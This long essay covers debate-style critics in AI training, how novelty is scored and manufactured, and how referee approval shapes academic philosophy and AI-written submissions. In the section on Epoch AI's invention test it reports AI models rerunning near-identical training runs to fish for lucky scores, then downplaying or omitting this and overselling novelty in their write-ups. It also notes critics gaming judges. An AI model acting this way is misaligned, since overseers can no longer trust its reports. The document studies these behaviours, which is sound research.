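Training a critic takes a lot of resources, and a fixed one may do nearly as well. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that used selection instead of training. For each of 28 questions involving programs, visual puzzles and formal proofs, a Claude model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the author submitted the best of n solutions and the critic submitted the most damaging of m critiques.

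On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference on average. A researcher reports in a follow-up comment on the post that extra critiques helped a great deal when the judge's scores were averaged over all of them, but added little in most settings when used to find the most damaging one. An editor with ten critiques of a draft should therefore probably average the resulting scores.

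On some programming questions a stronger critic helped, because it could calculate a counterexample. One program was supposed to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, its formula gives 6. The weaker critic miscalculated and agreed with the formula. The stronger one gave 4 as the answer, and the judge's confidence in the program dropped to zero. The correct answer is 5, since the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four steps on average. The stronger critic was right that the program was wrong, but it convinced the judge with a false number, which shows that a judge can be persuaded by the form of a counterexample without checking it.

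Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train both roles. The two results may be compatible, because choosing among 10 or 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which an author can learn tricks that work on every question. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that a stronger critic might start to matter only once the author has learned to exploit the ordinary one.

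A critic also has to know more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recommend using debate only where the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They add in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the judge also needs a certain minimum ability. Even a knowledgeable critic may fail to convince the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the true answers, it learned to recognize wrong solutions but was slow to learn to persuade.

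### From mathematics to free will

In philosophy, nobody can plot the curve of the judge's reliability, because nobody has the true answers needed to do it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. That would reveal errors the stronger model can recognize, but not those it shares with the judge. Claude Opus 4, for instance, mistakenly praised the objection that a premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs already contains an "ought". If both models did this, the judge would look reliable while the critic learned to repeat the objection.

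Some tricks that seldom worked for the critic in mathematics would probably work better in philosophy. The judge usually rejected complaints about ambiguous wording, since a competition problem normally has one sensible reading. But a critic of a philosophical argument can always ask what "free" or "could have done otherwise" means, and sometimes that is the best objection, so the judge has to decide whether the ambiguity affects the argument.

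A word limit can also favour the wrong side. The objection "The first premise already contains an ought" takes seven words, and explaining why it is mistaken takes many more. Kenton and colleagues capped the author's replies as well as the critiques, and under such a rule a critic could raise more bad objections than the author has room to answer. A limit can also shut out good objections. Socrates' example of the borrowed weapon would fit into 150 words, but an objection to a long argument may need more if it depends on how the author uses a term in three different places. Limiting the critic to one objection, with more space to explain it, might work better, although nobody has shown that this would keep the judge from being misled.

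Answers that reject the question are also hard to judge. The researchers told the mathematical author that all the questions were solvable, and they listed declaring a problem flawed among the ways of gaming the judge. But if someone asks at exactly what age children become responsible for their actions, the best answer may be that there is no exact age. An author could also learn to reject every hard question this way. The judge would have to consider whether the author has explained what is wrong with the particular question, and the critic could try to answer that question.

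Philosophy has one advantage because a judge of philosophical arguments can mark a draft down for a bad step even if the conclusion is true. The judge in the experiment had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Finding a bad step was not enough to determine that, so the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself.

Still, existing evidence gives little reason to expect that training a critic will work on the most disputed questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* covers conceptual questions in AI research but excludes those that involve value judgements. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that learning through debate can be very sensitive to errors in the judge's feedback, and that it can work less well when debaters compete than when they cooperate. A cooperative critic might earn its reward by helping the author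 fix a flaw in an argument, or by helping the author hide it.

### A philosophical version of the experiment

To find out, researchers would need to train the author in at least three ways: with no critic, with a fixed critic, and with a critic that trains alongside it. The amount of training and the learning rate should be the same in each. Instead of using the answer key, experts would then rate drafts from several stages of training without knowing which version of the author produced them. Their ratings would never be used in the reward.

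This is feasible only for large effects. If readers judge each draft "sound" or "unsound", 100 drafts from each of two stages would usually be enough to detect a fall from 70% sound to 50%. Measuring a difference like the one between 74.7% and 72.6% with a standard error of one point would take nearly 4,000 drafts from each version. Reading 100 drafts from each of six stages in each of three kinds of training means 1,800 readings, or 900 hours at half an hour each. The experiment could therefore test whether a critic prevents a collapse, but probably not whether it raises the peak slightly.

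After rating the drafts, the experts should also rate a sample of the critiques. If the critic wins more often while its objections get worse, it is gaming the judge. Researchers could then try the two changes that Wells and colleagues propose: penalizing the critic when the author can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They should also compare several word limits, and allow the judge to find that a draft has no serious flaw or that the question rests on a mistake. Only some of the questions should rest on a mistake, so that the researchers can see whether the author rejects the right ones.

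A critic that gets no reward for conceding will stop conceding, as the "honest broker" did. Researchers could mix arguments that have planted flaws with sound ones, which would let them reward the critic for a correct verdict in at least some cases. They would have to replace these arguments regularly, because the critic could learn to recognize the style of the planted flaws.

Before any training, researchers can run a much cheaper test that Elasky and colleagues recommend for debates in general. The researchers would compare the judge's verdicts with and without the critic's objections on a small set of arguments that experts have already assessed. If the objections don't make the judge more accurate, the researchers should look for a better critic or judge before starting the training.

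## Telling new ideas from manufactured novelty

A draft can survive every objection because someone else worked out the replies decades ago, so an editor who wants philosophy to progress also asks whether the idea is new. Authors and models can meet that demand with manufactured novelty, which is a set of labels, combinations or distinctions that look new but contain no new insight.

### Three ways to score novelty

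The easiest method measures how similar a draft is to a library of existing texts. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is 1 if their lists match and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. A draft counts as new if its similarity to every text in the library is low.

But wording and style also affect these measures. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 language models for metaphors about 12 topics, such as time and love. Telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés raised one measure of the answers' spread from 13.8 to 44.8. Another model sorted the answers by their core idea. The effective number of ideas, which gives little weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that could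 be chance. The count is rough because the sorting model could not classify about 40% of the answers to the most effective prompts. Still, a developer who rewarded spread could triple the score without a clear increase in the number of ideas.

A second method is to ask a judge how new the draft seems. Judges can compare it only with what they have read and remember, so a specialist in recent work on free will may mistake an ancient argument for a new one.

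The third method is to search the literature and count an idea as new if nothing similar turns up. To test such searches, Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new research proposals. When two models from 2024 were given a proposal alongside its source, each detected the copying in 89% of cases. When they had to find the source with an academic search engine, they succeeded in only 51% and 69%. The scholarly search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 disguised papers they were tested on. Newer tools may do better. Because all the test proposals were copies, the experiment didn't measure how often the models would mistake original work for a copy.

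### Five cheap routes to a new paper

The simplest way to manufacture novelty is to rename a known view. In one invented draft, "attunement compatibilism" is presented as a new view on which people act freely when their choices "are attuned to their considerations". Replacing that phrase with "respond to reasons" gives the familiar view defended in several of the editor's other drafts.

An author can also apply a known position to a new topic, as in "A Kantian Account of Ghosting". Kantians hold that we must not treat people merely as means, and the draft concludes that someone who ends a friendship by no longer answering messages treats the friend merely as a means. Perhaps nobody has published this conclusion, but a reader who knows Kant could have guessed it from the title.

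A third draft distinguishes "upstream freedom", in forming an intention, from "downstream freedom", in carrying it out. In every case the draft discusses, people have both or neither, so the distinction doesn't change its conclusion about any of them. It could be useful if people sometimes had one without the other.

Old sources can also supply ideas that look new. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus compared a person to a cylinder. Someone has to push the cylinder, but it rolls because of its shape. In the same way, events prompt a choice, but character determines it. An author could replace the cylinder with a bowling ball and not mention Chrysippus. Scholars of ancient philosophy would notice, so copying from an untranslated dissertation would be harder to detect.

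Finally, an author can deny a truism. The claim that nobody has ever kept a promise is plainly false, so hardly any philosopher has defended it, and a judge who rewards unfamiliar claims will score it highly.

The second route can produce tens of thousands of papers from 120 familiar ingredients. For example, 50 philosophical positions, 50 topics and 20 argumentative devices, such as the thought experiment or the infinite regress, combine into 50 × 50 × 20 = 50,000 papers. A model that wrote one a minute would finish in five weeks. Each further topic, such as a newly released gadget, would add another 1,000. If journals had already published 5,000 of the combinations, a perfect literature search would still classify the other 45,000 as new.

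Once authors manufacture novelty, apparent novelty can become a bad sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of submissions contain a real insight, and that judges find 60% of these unfamiliar but only 30% of the rest. An unfamiliar submission then has an 18% chance of containing an insight. If authors without an insight learn to make 90% of their submissions look unfamiliar, that chance drops to 7%, below the 10% chance for a submission picked at random.

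### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Most of the evidence about machine-made novelty comes from computer science. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one research proposal each. They also built a system around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that wrote proposals on the same topics. A model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing who had written which. The reviewers rated the AI proposals 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human ones 4.84.

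The AI proposals had been through much more selection than the human ones. The system generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, expanded the rest and submitted the winners of a tournament judged by a model that could tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones 71% of the time. Most of the human authors thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

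The reviewers' scores were also an unreliable measure. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which proposals were among the best or worst only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model judge agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their novelty scores (0.73) and barely with their feasibility scores (0.10), so an author who wanted a high overall score had good reason to aim for novelty.

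Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers were randomly assigned ideas within topics they had chosen. They spent 103 hours on average, were not allowed to change the core method, and wrote a short paper about the results. Fifty-eight experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

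| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

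The fall in novelty scores is puzzling because carrying out an idea can't change whether someone had it before. Perhaps the finished papers made it easier to see how close the methods were to known ones. Or reviewers disappointed by the results may have marked down everything, since novelty and excitement scores also tended to go together in the first study. Si and colleagues did not separate these explanations. Either way, the proposals had made the ideas seem better than they were.

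Gupta and Pruthi looked for copying directly by giving 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents, most from the system that Si's team had built, and telling them to assume that something in the documents was plagiarized. In 24% of the documents, the experts found a method that matched earlier work step by step or took large parts from two or three papers without credit, and the original authors confirmed it. The figure is 36% if it includes cases in which the original authors could not be reached. One proposal that Si's team had published as a showcase used the term "resonance graph" for what an earlier paper had called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected, and the rest of the method matched too. The reviewers in the first study, who were asked to score novelty, had missed the match.

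The instruction to assume plagiarism may have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases, the original authors lowered the experts' similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts also saw no human proposals, so nobody knows how often they would have found plagiarism in those. But the confirmed cases show that readers can find more copied ideas by looking for an idea's source than by asking how new it seems.

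### Whether a thousand drafts contain a thousand ideas

Of the 4,000 ideas per topic in the first study, only about 200 were distinct, and the share of new ones kept falling as the system generated more. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) doubted that an editor could get more variety by using several models. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

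Schaeffer and colleagues object that these numbers need a better comparison. In the same team's data, answers that express different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, largely because they respond to the same request, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the sameness is real but smaller than it looked. It is also unclear whether people's answers would vary more. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models in Jiang's data chose a river in 90% of their answers, but people have made that comparison since antiquity.

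The objection also applies to the count of 200 distinct ideas, because Si and colleagues treated ideas as duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.8. They used a different embedding model, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they may have counted some different ideas as duplicates. An editor should have a reader group a sample of drafts by their main argument and count the groups.

Training can reduce variety further. An online digest of conference papers, *Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself*, reports an experiment with reinforcement learning on research ideas. Two stock solutions accounted for 51 of 128 sampled ideas at the start and 119 of 128 later in training.

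More recent evidence is mixed. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a manuscript written entirely by a system called The AI Scientist passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so the result is better evidence of competence than of originality. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of ideas that models propose with the range in human papers, and cites evidence that model-written reviews focus less on novelty than expert reviews do. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on an automated reviewer alone, and finds three more kinds of failure when reviewers also examine the material behind a paper.

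### An invention that had to work

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent something whose value anyone could measure. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time, without internet access, to invent a method for training language models that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

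On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. After a correction for how much its method slowed training, the figure was 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a lucky score, which is best-of-n selection applied to noise. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out entirely.

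Both write-ups also oversold their novelty. They explained the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier research, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had built on it. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human paper during training, did something similar. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method and never mentioned its source. Fable 5.1 presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. The equivalents in a philosophy paper would be reviving an earlier idea without credit and emphasizing a distinction that makes little difference to the argument.

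This test covered only one invention, and a hard one. It compared the models with a published human success, not with the human attempts that failed. Owen and Bye call the results early and expect progress, since recent models do far better than those of a year before, so the percentages may soon be out of date. For a philosophy editor, the write-ups are more worrying than the percentages, because an editor usually has only the write-up to judge by.

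### Putting a philosophical idea to work

Readers can give a proposal credit for results it does not have yet. In the first study by Si's team, several reviewers liked an idea provided the experiments succeeded. Once researchers had run the experiments, reviewers noticed weak results, missing comparisons and high costs. Epoch AI could likewise check how much each new mechanism contributed to the score.

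Philosophers can check whether an argument depends on an idea, even though they can't run the argument and measure the result. The easiest way is to remove the idea and see whether the conclusion still follows from the other premises. If it still follows without the distinction between upstream and downstream freedom, for example, the distinction added nothing to the argument.

A more demanding test is to give a one-page summary of the idea to a philosopher who didn't help write the draft, and ask them to apply it to a problem the draft doesn't mention. The tracing view, which blames the drunk driver for his earlier choice to drink, can be applied to a surgeon who stays up all night before an operation. It implies that she is to blame for her mistakes if she could have foreseen them, and it raises the question of whether she is still to blame if the hospital kept her up. Attunement compatibilism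 would only repeat what the older view implies.

An editor could test a novelty score by having ten philosophers each spend a week on a different idea, five from drafts that scored high and five from drafts that scored low, without telling them which. Other readers would then judge the resulting work. Ten projects would reveal only a very large difference, and the results would depend partly on each philosopher's skill. But if the high-scoring ideas led to no better work, the editor would have little reason to select for the score.

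### In defence of recombination

Philosophers have also made real progress by recombining old materials. In the 17th century, John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see. The door is locked, so he cannot leave, but he stays willingly. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt described a man who decides by himself to do something, while a bystander waits to interfere if the man shows any sign of deciding otherwise. The bystander never has to act. The man seems responsible for what he does, although he could not have done anything else.

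Frankfurt applied an old kind of example to an old question, so a novelty score based on the question and the kind of example would have been low. But many philosophers had argued that determinism rules out moral responsibility because it leaves people no alternatives, and his example was meant to show that people can be responsible without alternatives. Philosophers still disagree about whether it succeeds.

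The grid of 50,000 papers may therefore contain some good ones. If one in 1,000 were good, there would be 50. An editor who rejected all recombination would lose all 50, while one who accepted every unpublished combination would have to find them among tens of thousands of others.

A strict filter can also reject an idea whose importance takes time to show. In 1879 Gottlob Frege published a notation for statements about "all" and "some" that became a foundation of modern logic. The logician Ernst Schröder reviewed it and thought it largely repeated the work of George Boole. Schröder knew Boole's work, the nearest predecessor, very well, but still misjudged how much Frege had added.

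### Three questions for a draft

The editor can ask what a draft's nearest predecessor is, what the draft claims once its new terms are gone, and which existing argument must change if it is right. For the examples above, the answers might look like this:

| Draft | Nearest predecessor | Claim without the new terms | Argument that must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attunement compatibilism | The view that freedom is responding to reasons | People act freely when they respond to reasons | None |
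| Kantian account of ghosting | Kantian work on respect | Dropping a friend without a word treats the friend merely as a means | None |
| Upstream and downstream freedom | Theories with a single kind of freedom | People are free in both ways or in neither | None |
| The bowling ball | Chrysippus's cylinder | Events prompt a choice, but character determines it | None that Chrysippus had not already challenged |
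| Nobody has ever kept a promise | None | The same | Almost every theory of promising |
| Frankfurt's bystander | Locke's locked room | People can be responsible even if they could not have done otherwise | The argument that determinism rules out responsibility by removing alternatives |

The denied truism does well on the last question because the editor answers that question assuming the claim is right. So the editor also has to ask what reason the draft gives for believing the claim.

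Authors should name the nearest predecessor to their idea, but they may choose a distant one to look more original. A second reader, preferably from a neighbouring field, should therefore assume that a closer one exists and search for it. Including some human-written drafts would show how often such a reader finds a match in ordinary work. Once the reader has a candidate, a model can help compare the two texts, since the models in Gupta and Pruthi's experiment were much better at comparing than at searching. If the predecessor's author is alive, the editor can ask them whether the match is real.

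An idea with a close predecessor can still be new. To find out, the editor should ask for a case about which the two views disagree, or an objection that only one of them can answer. The man in Locke's locked room could have decided to leave and tried the door, so a critic can say that he had an alternative after all. Frankfurt's small change was to add a bystander who would have prevented even the decision, which blocks the critic's reply.

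Authors can game the last question by naming an argument that nobody makes. They should have to cite a published argument, identify the premise their paper casts doubt on, and describe how the argument's defenders could respond. The paper on ghosting could pass if it included a case in which the Kantian principle gives a verdict that Kantians can't accept. When nobody can name either a predecessor or an argument that must change, the editor can keep the draft on file and ask again in a year.

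## What referee approval has selected for in academic philosophy

A paper can have no close predecessor and force its critics to change an argument, yet settle a question that hardly anyone had reason to ask. Its publication in a journal depends on referees. Universities hire and promote philosophers largely for their publications, so philosophers who want a career must repeatedly win the approval of a few anonymous specialists. The journal system therefore optimizes a proxy, referee approval, though much more slowly than an editor with a thousand drafts. Philosophers disagree about whether this has been good for their subject.

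### Truths about a game nobody plays

Dennett (2007), in *Higher Order Truths about Chmess*, warns graduate students against research that is difficult, correct and pointless. He begins with chess. Anyone can work out from the rules that White has exactly 20 possible first moves, but other truths are very hard to find. For example, a computer discovered a forced win that takes over 200 moves without a capture, far longer than anyone had imagined.

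Dennett then invents chmess, which is chess with a king that can move two squares. Chmess has as many truths as chess, and they are just as hard to discover. But people play chess and care about it, while Dennett sees no reason to spend time on chmess.

If people did study chmess, they would make mistakes, and correcting these would become a research field of its own. Smith would claim that Jones's proof has a gap. Someone else would reply that Smith relies on Brown's lemma, which Garfinkle has recently challenged. Dennett calls such claims the higher-order truths of chmess. Finding them can take brilliance, and a paper about them could be consistent, original and able to withstand objections. A referee who checked only for those qualities would have to recommend it.

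Such a field can grow without anyone being foolish or cynical. Dennett describes a bright student who doubts his own talent and gets an A for a paper on a fashionable topic. Encouraged, he learns the rules of the debate, competes with other students who are good at it, and stops questioning its assumptions. Dennett also describes an eminent professor who overstates a thesis. A dozen young philosophers publish refutations and soon become experts on one another's responses. In both cases, the people best qualified to judge the debate all have a stake in continuing it.

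Dennett suggests testing a question by trying to interest bright undergraduates, or people outside academic philosophy, in it. Frankfurt's bystander case would probably pass, since a juror might want to know whether a man who had no alternative can be guilty. The fifth reply about how the bystander detects the man's intentions might fail. But Dennett treats failure only as a warning sign, because some topics that put outsiders off are well worth pursuing.

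### Problems that outlive their purpose

In his 2011 article "Philosophy Inside Out", Philip Kitcher is more concerned with questions that, unlike chmess, once had a purpose. Following John Dewey, he holds that philosophical questions grow out of the concerns of a particular time. Philosophers turn those concerns into technical problems, which their successors keep working on after the concerns have faded. Kitcher compares the profession to musicians who compete at ever harder finger exercises and look down on colleagues who still play for an audience. He wants philosophers to start instead from what people now know, especially through science, and what they have reason to value.

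Kitcher connects this decline to careers in a letter to the London Review of Books (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2023). He parodies the typical article as "A's defense of Y-ism against B's version of the Z-objection" and says such articles fill the journals that confer professional status.

It is often hard to tell whether a problem has outlived its purpose. Augustine wanted to know how God could justly punish people for sins he had foreseen. Few philosophers who debate free will today worry about that, but courts still have to decide whom to punish, so the old problem now has a different use. Critics have also replied that Kitcher's picture of analytic philosophy as mainly the analysis of concepts is decades out of date.

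### How a taste can spread without a plan

Dennett and Kitcher describe what individual philosophers do. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) use a model of laboratory science to show how rewards could change a whole profession even if every member acted in good faith. They point out that natural selection needs only variation, consequences for survival or reproduction, and inheritance. Research habits meet these conditions because they vary, some lead to more publications and so to jobs, and students learn them from successful supervisors.

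The simulation has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, 10% of which are true. A new positive result always gets published and a new negative one never does. In each round, one of the older laboratories closes. The most successful of ten randomly chosen laboratories then founds a new one, which inherits its founder's methods with small random changes.

More effort (e) makes a laboratory slower but more reliable. It starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e per round. If it detects 80% of true hypotheses, it wrongly confirms a false one with probability 0.8 / (1 + 0.2e). These formulas give the following results:

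| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False hypotheses confirmed | Publications per 100 rounds | Publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 10 | 80% | 27% | 26 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one in the table, so its methods spread. In the simulations, average effort fell and the share of false findings rose. Allowing laboratories to repeat one another's studies slowed the decline but did not stop it.

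Selection of this kind could easily happen in philosophy. Students learn from their supervisors what a good question looks like, and those who publish get jobs and students of their own. Careful work takes longer, and *time for slow philosophy* describes the current career system as strongly favouring quantity.

Other assumptions of Smaldino and McElreath's model fit philosophy badly. The model's hypotheses are strictly true or false, and experiments can test them. A referee for a scientific journal can't see the experiments that a laboratory left out, but a referee for a philosophy journal can read the whole argument. So the model gives no reason to think that most published philosophy is false. It does show how a habit that referees reward can take over a profession, whether or not it is good for the subject.

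The model also leaves out the fact that successful authors become the next referees, which matters in philosophy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of philosophers work on puzzles that arise only within the journals, and that this work gets them twice as many academic posts per person as other philosophers, and so twice as many students who go on to do the same kind of work. The ratio of puzzle-solvers to others then doubles with each academic generation, and their share rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%. If they also prefer papers like their own when they referee, the change is faster.

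Pressure to publish need not have this effect. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) model laboratories that can use effort to choose better hypotheses as well as to test them. Effort collapsed when every hypothesis had a fixed chance of being true, whether 1% or 25%. But when laboratories could raise the chance from 1% towards 25% by working harder, effort increased and false positives stayed rare. A laboratory that cut corners picked worse hypotheses, and its own tests still rejected many of them, so it published less. But a community that was already careless enough could remain careless.

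Spending a year choosing a good question helps a philosopher's career if referees reject papers on pointless questions, but the year is wasted in career terms if referees judge only how well the author argues.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

Leading philosophy journals often accept fewer than one submission in ten. A review of Neil Levy's *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* links to a 2016 post by Neil Sinhababu with the heading "2000 spaces for 10,000 papers". If each of those papers went to five journals on average, the journals would accept 2,000 of 50,000 submissions, or 4%, although one paper in five would eventually appear. A low acceptance rate therefore makes the system look more selective than it is, and doesn't show which papers get through.

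Chance plays a large part in which papers referees approve. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported that they had resubmitted 12 published psychology articles, under invented names, to the journals that had printed them. The journals recognized three and rejected eight of the other nine. Even a journal that publishes only excellent papers could produce a similar result. Suppose it receives 1,000 papers, of which 150 are excellent, and has room for 50. It has to reject two thirds of the excellent ones, so it would probably reject a paper it had already published if someone resubmitted it.

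Such a journal still has three excellent papers for every place, so a mild preference for a familiar kind of problem may determine who gets published and who gets a job. Referees can therefore be good at keeping out bad work and still push the profession towards their own taste.

Citations are unevenly distributed. The sociologist Kieran Healy looked at articles that four leading philosophy journals published between 1993 and 2013, and found that roughly a fifth had never been cited and about half had been cited five times or fewer. But a rarely cited article may be good, and the professor in Dennett's story gets a dozen citations for an overstatement.

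There is less evidence about what referees reward. Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* discusses a paper which argues that mainstream journals judge submissions by particular standards of rigour and clarity, and so favour one approach to philosophy over others. That argument is about the journals' criteria. Showing how referees apply them would require comparing accepted papers with rejected ones, which journals rarely release.

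In other fields, researchers can measure some of the effects of pressure to publish. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences. Power to detect small effects averaged 24% and did not improve between 1960 and 2011, although methodologists complained about it for most of that time. They also cite a finding that words such as "innovative" and "novel" became at least 25 times as common in biomedical abstracts between 1974 and 2014. A researcher could count such words in philosophy journals, but philosophy has no equivalent of statistical power, which researchers agree is desirable and know how to calculate.

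The claim that philosophy has drifted towards chmess rests on the judgement of experienced observers, not on measurement. Dennett's essay contains no data, and Kitcher argues mainly from examples. Philosophers do write narrower papers for smaller audiences than Dewey did, but chemists have also become more specialised since his time, so narrower papers alone don't show a drift towards chmess.

### In defence of narrow work

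Technical puzzles sometimes produce tools that other philosophers need. At 17, Saul Kripke proved a new result in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, using a mathematical model of possible worlds. Few people outside philosophy could have seen its point. The London Review of Books review of Kitcher's *What's the Use of Philosophy?* describes how Kripke went on to revive neglected questions in metaphysics, such as what makes us the particular people we are.

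Dennett himself would let philosophers pursue a thousand projects, though he expects 995 of them to fail. If nobody can tell in advance which five will succeed, a profession that wants those five has to accept the others too. A referee who rejected papers for seeming unimportant would make mistakes like Schröder's about Frege, and would probably favour topics that are already fashionable.

Narrow standards also protect readers, because a referee who insists on explicit premises makes it harder to win admiration by being obscure. Referees catch a lot of bad work, but they also miss errors. Prindle Institute (2026) describes an article on performance-enhancing drugs that passed review at the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in August 2025. A published critique challenged its reasoning and references only in March 2026.

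### Telling drift from healthy specialization

How much work outside a debate uses its results is a better sign of drift than the number of papers about replies to replies, which could also grow because a field had solved its easy problems. Researchers could take the debates that began in each decade since the 1960s and count how often work on other subjects relied on them within 20 years. They would have to read the citing passages, since authors often mention a debate without needing anything from it. In a healthy field, most debates might have no outside use, but a few would have a lot. If total outside use per paper fell as competition for jobs increased, that would be evidence of drift, especially if books and invited papers from the same years showed no such fall.

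An experiment could test directly whether referees favor important questions. Philosophers would write pairs of short papers with equally good arguments, one on a question with obvious consequences and one on a puzzle like chmess. Referees who had agreed to join a study without knowing its purpose would each review one paper from a pair. If both kinds got similar recommendations, referee approval would not be selecting for importance. If the papers on puzzles did much worse, Dennett's worry would be considerably weaker.

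Changes in hiring would provide another test. *Time for slow philosophy* supports judging candidates on their best work instead of all their publications. If some departments did this and others didn't, researchers could compare what young philosophers in each group chose to work on. Ambitious philosophers might prefer the departments with the new rule, so the comparison should include what they wrote before they were hired.

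### Machine-written submissions

Language models have made papers much easier to produce, while referees' time remains scarce. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), Schuklenk, who has edited *Bioethics* for 25 years, attributes a steep rise in submissions to machine drafting. Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals* quotes his account of a batch of nonsensical papers, often with false university affiliations, which he suspected were meant to test whether the journal could detect them. The clearest figures come from management research, where submissions to *Organization Science* have risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT and their quality has declined, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026).

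Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, tried to measure how much machine-written text gets into print. He ran a detector on about 12,000 published papers, with the threshold set so that it flagged 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. For 2026 it flagged about 12%. The detector also flags text that a model has edited or translated, so the figure covers much more than machine-written arguments. Most of the texts came from preprint archives. The two journals he sampled separately, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, contributed only 568 papers, so the overall figure is weak evidence of what referees at leading journals let through.

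In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein explains that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, much as a heavy-handed supervisor might with a doctoral student. His aim is to discover "new, important truths" (quoted in Linacre 2026, *Philosophically speaking*), and he thinks using AI well leads to more of them.

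Within weeks the journal prohibited AI-authored content. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explained in a statement quoted in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* that journals both spread knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few other ways to identify talent. This reason would apply even if the machine-written article were excellent. Hiring committees use a publication as evidence about its author, and they lose that evidence if the author may have contributed little.

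Other journals have given different reasons. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, in a policy from October (BJPS 2026), describes philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding and not merely at generating truths. The journal prefers to be too strict rather than too permissive while the technology is changing. *Ethics* had already ruled out AI authors and required disclosure in December 2025. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy* (2026) objects that editors have no reason to believe a stranger's pledge, so such rules may lead them to trust people they know. Anonymous review exists partly to prevent that. Schuklenk thinks editors should stop policing authorship altogether.

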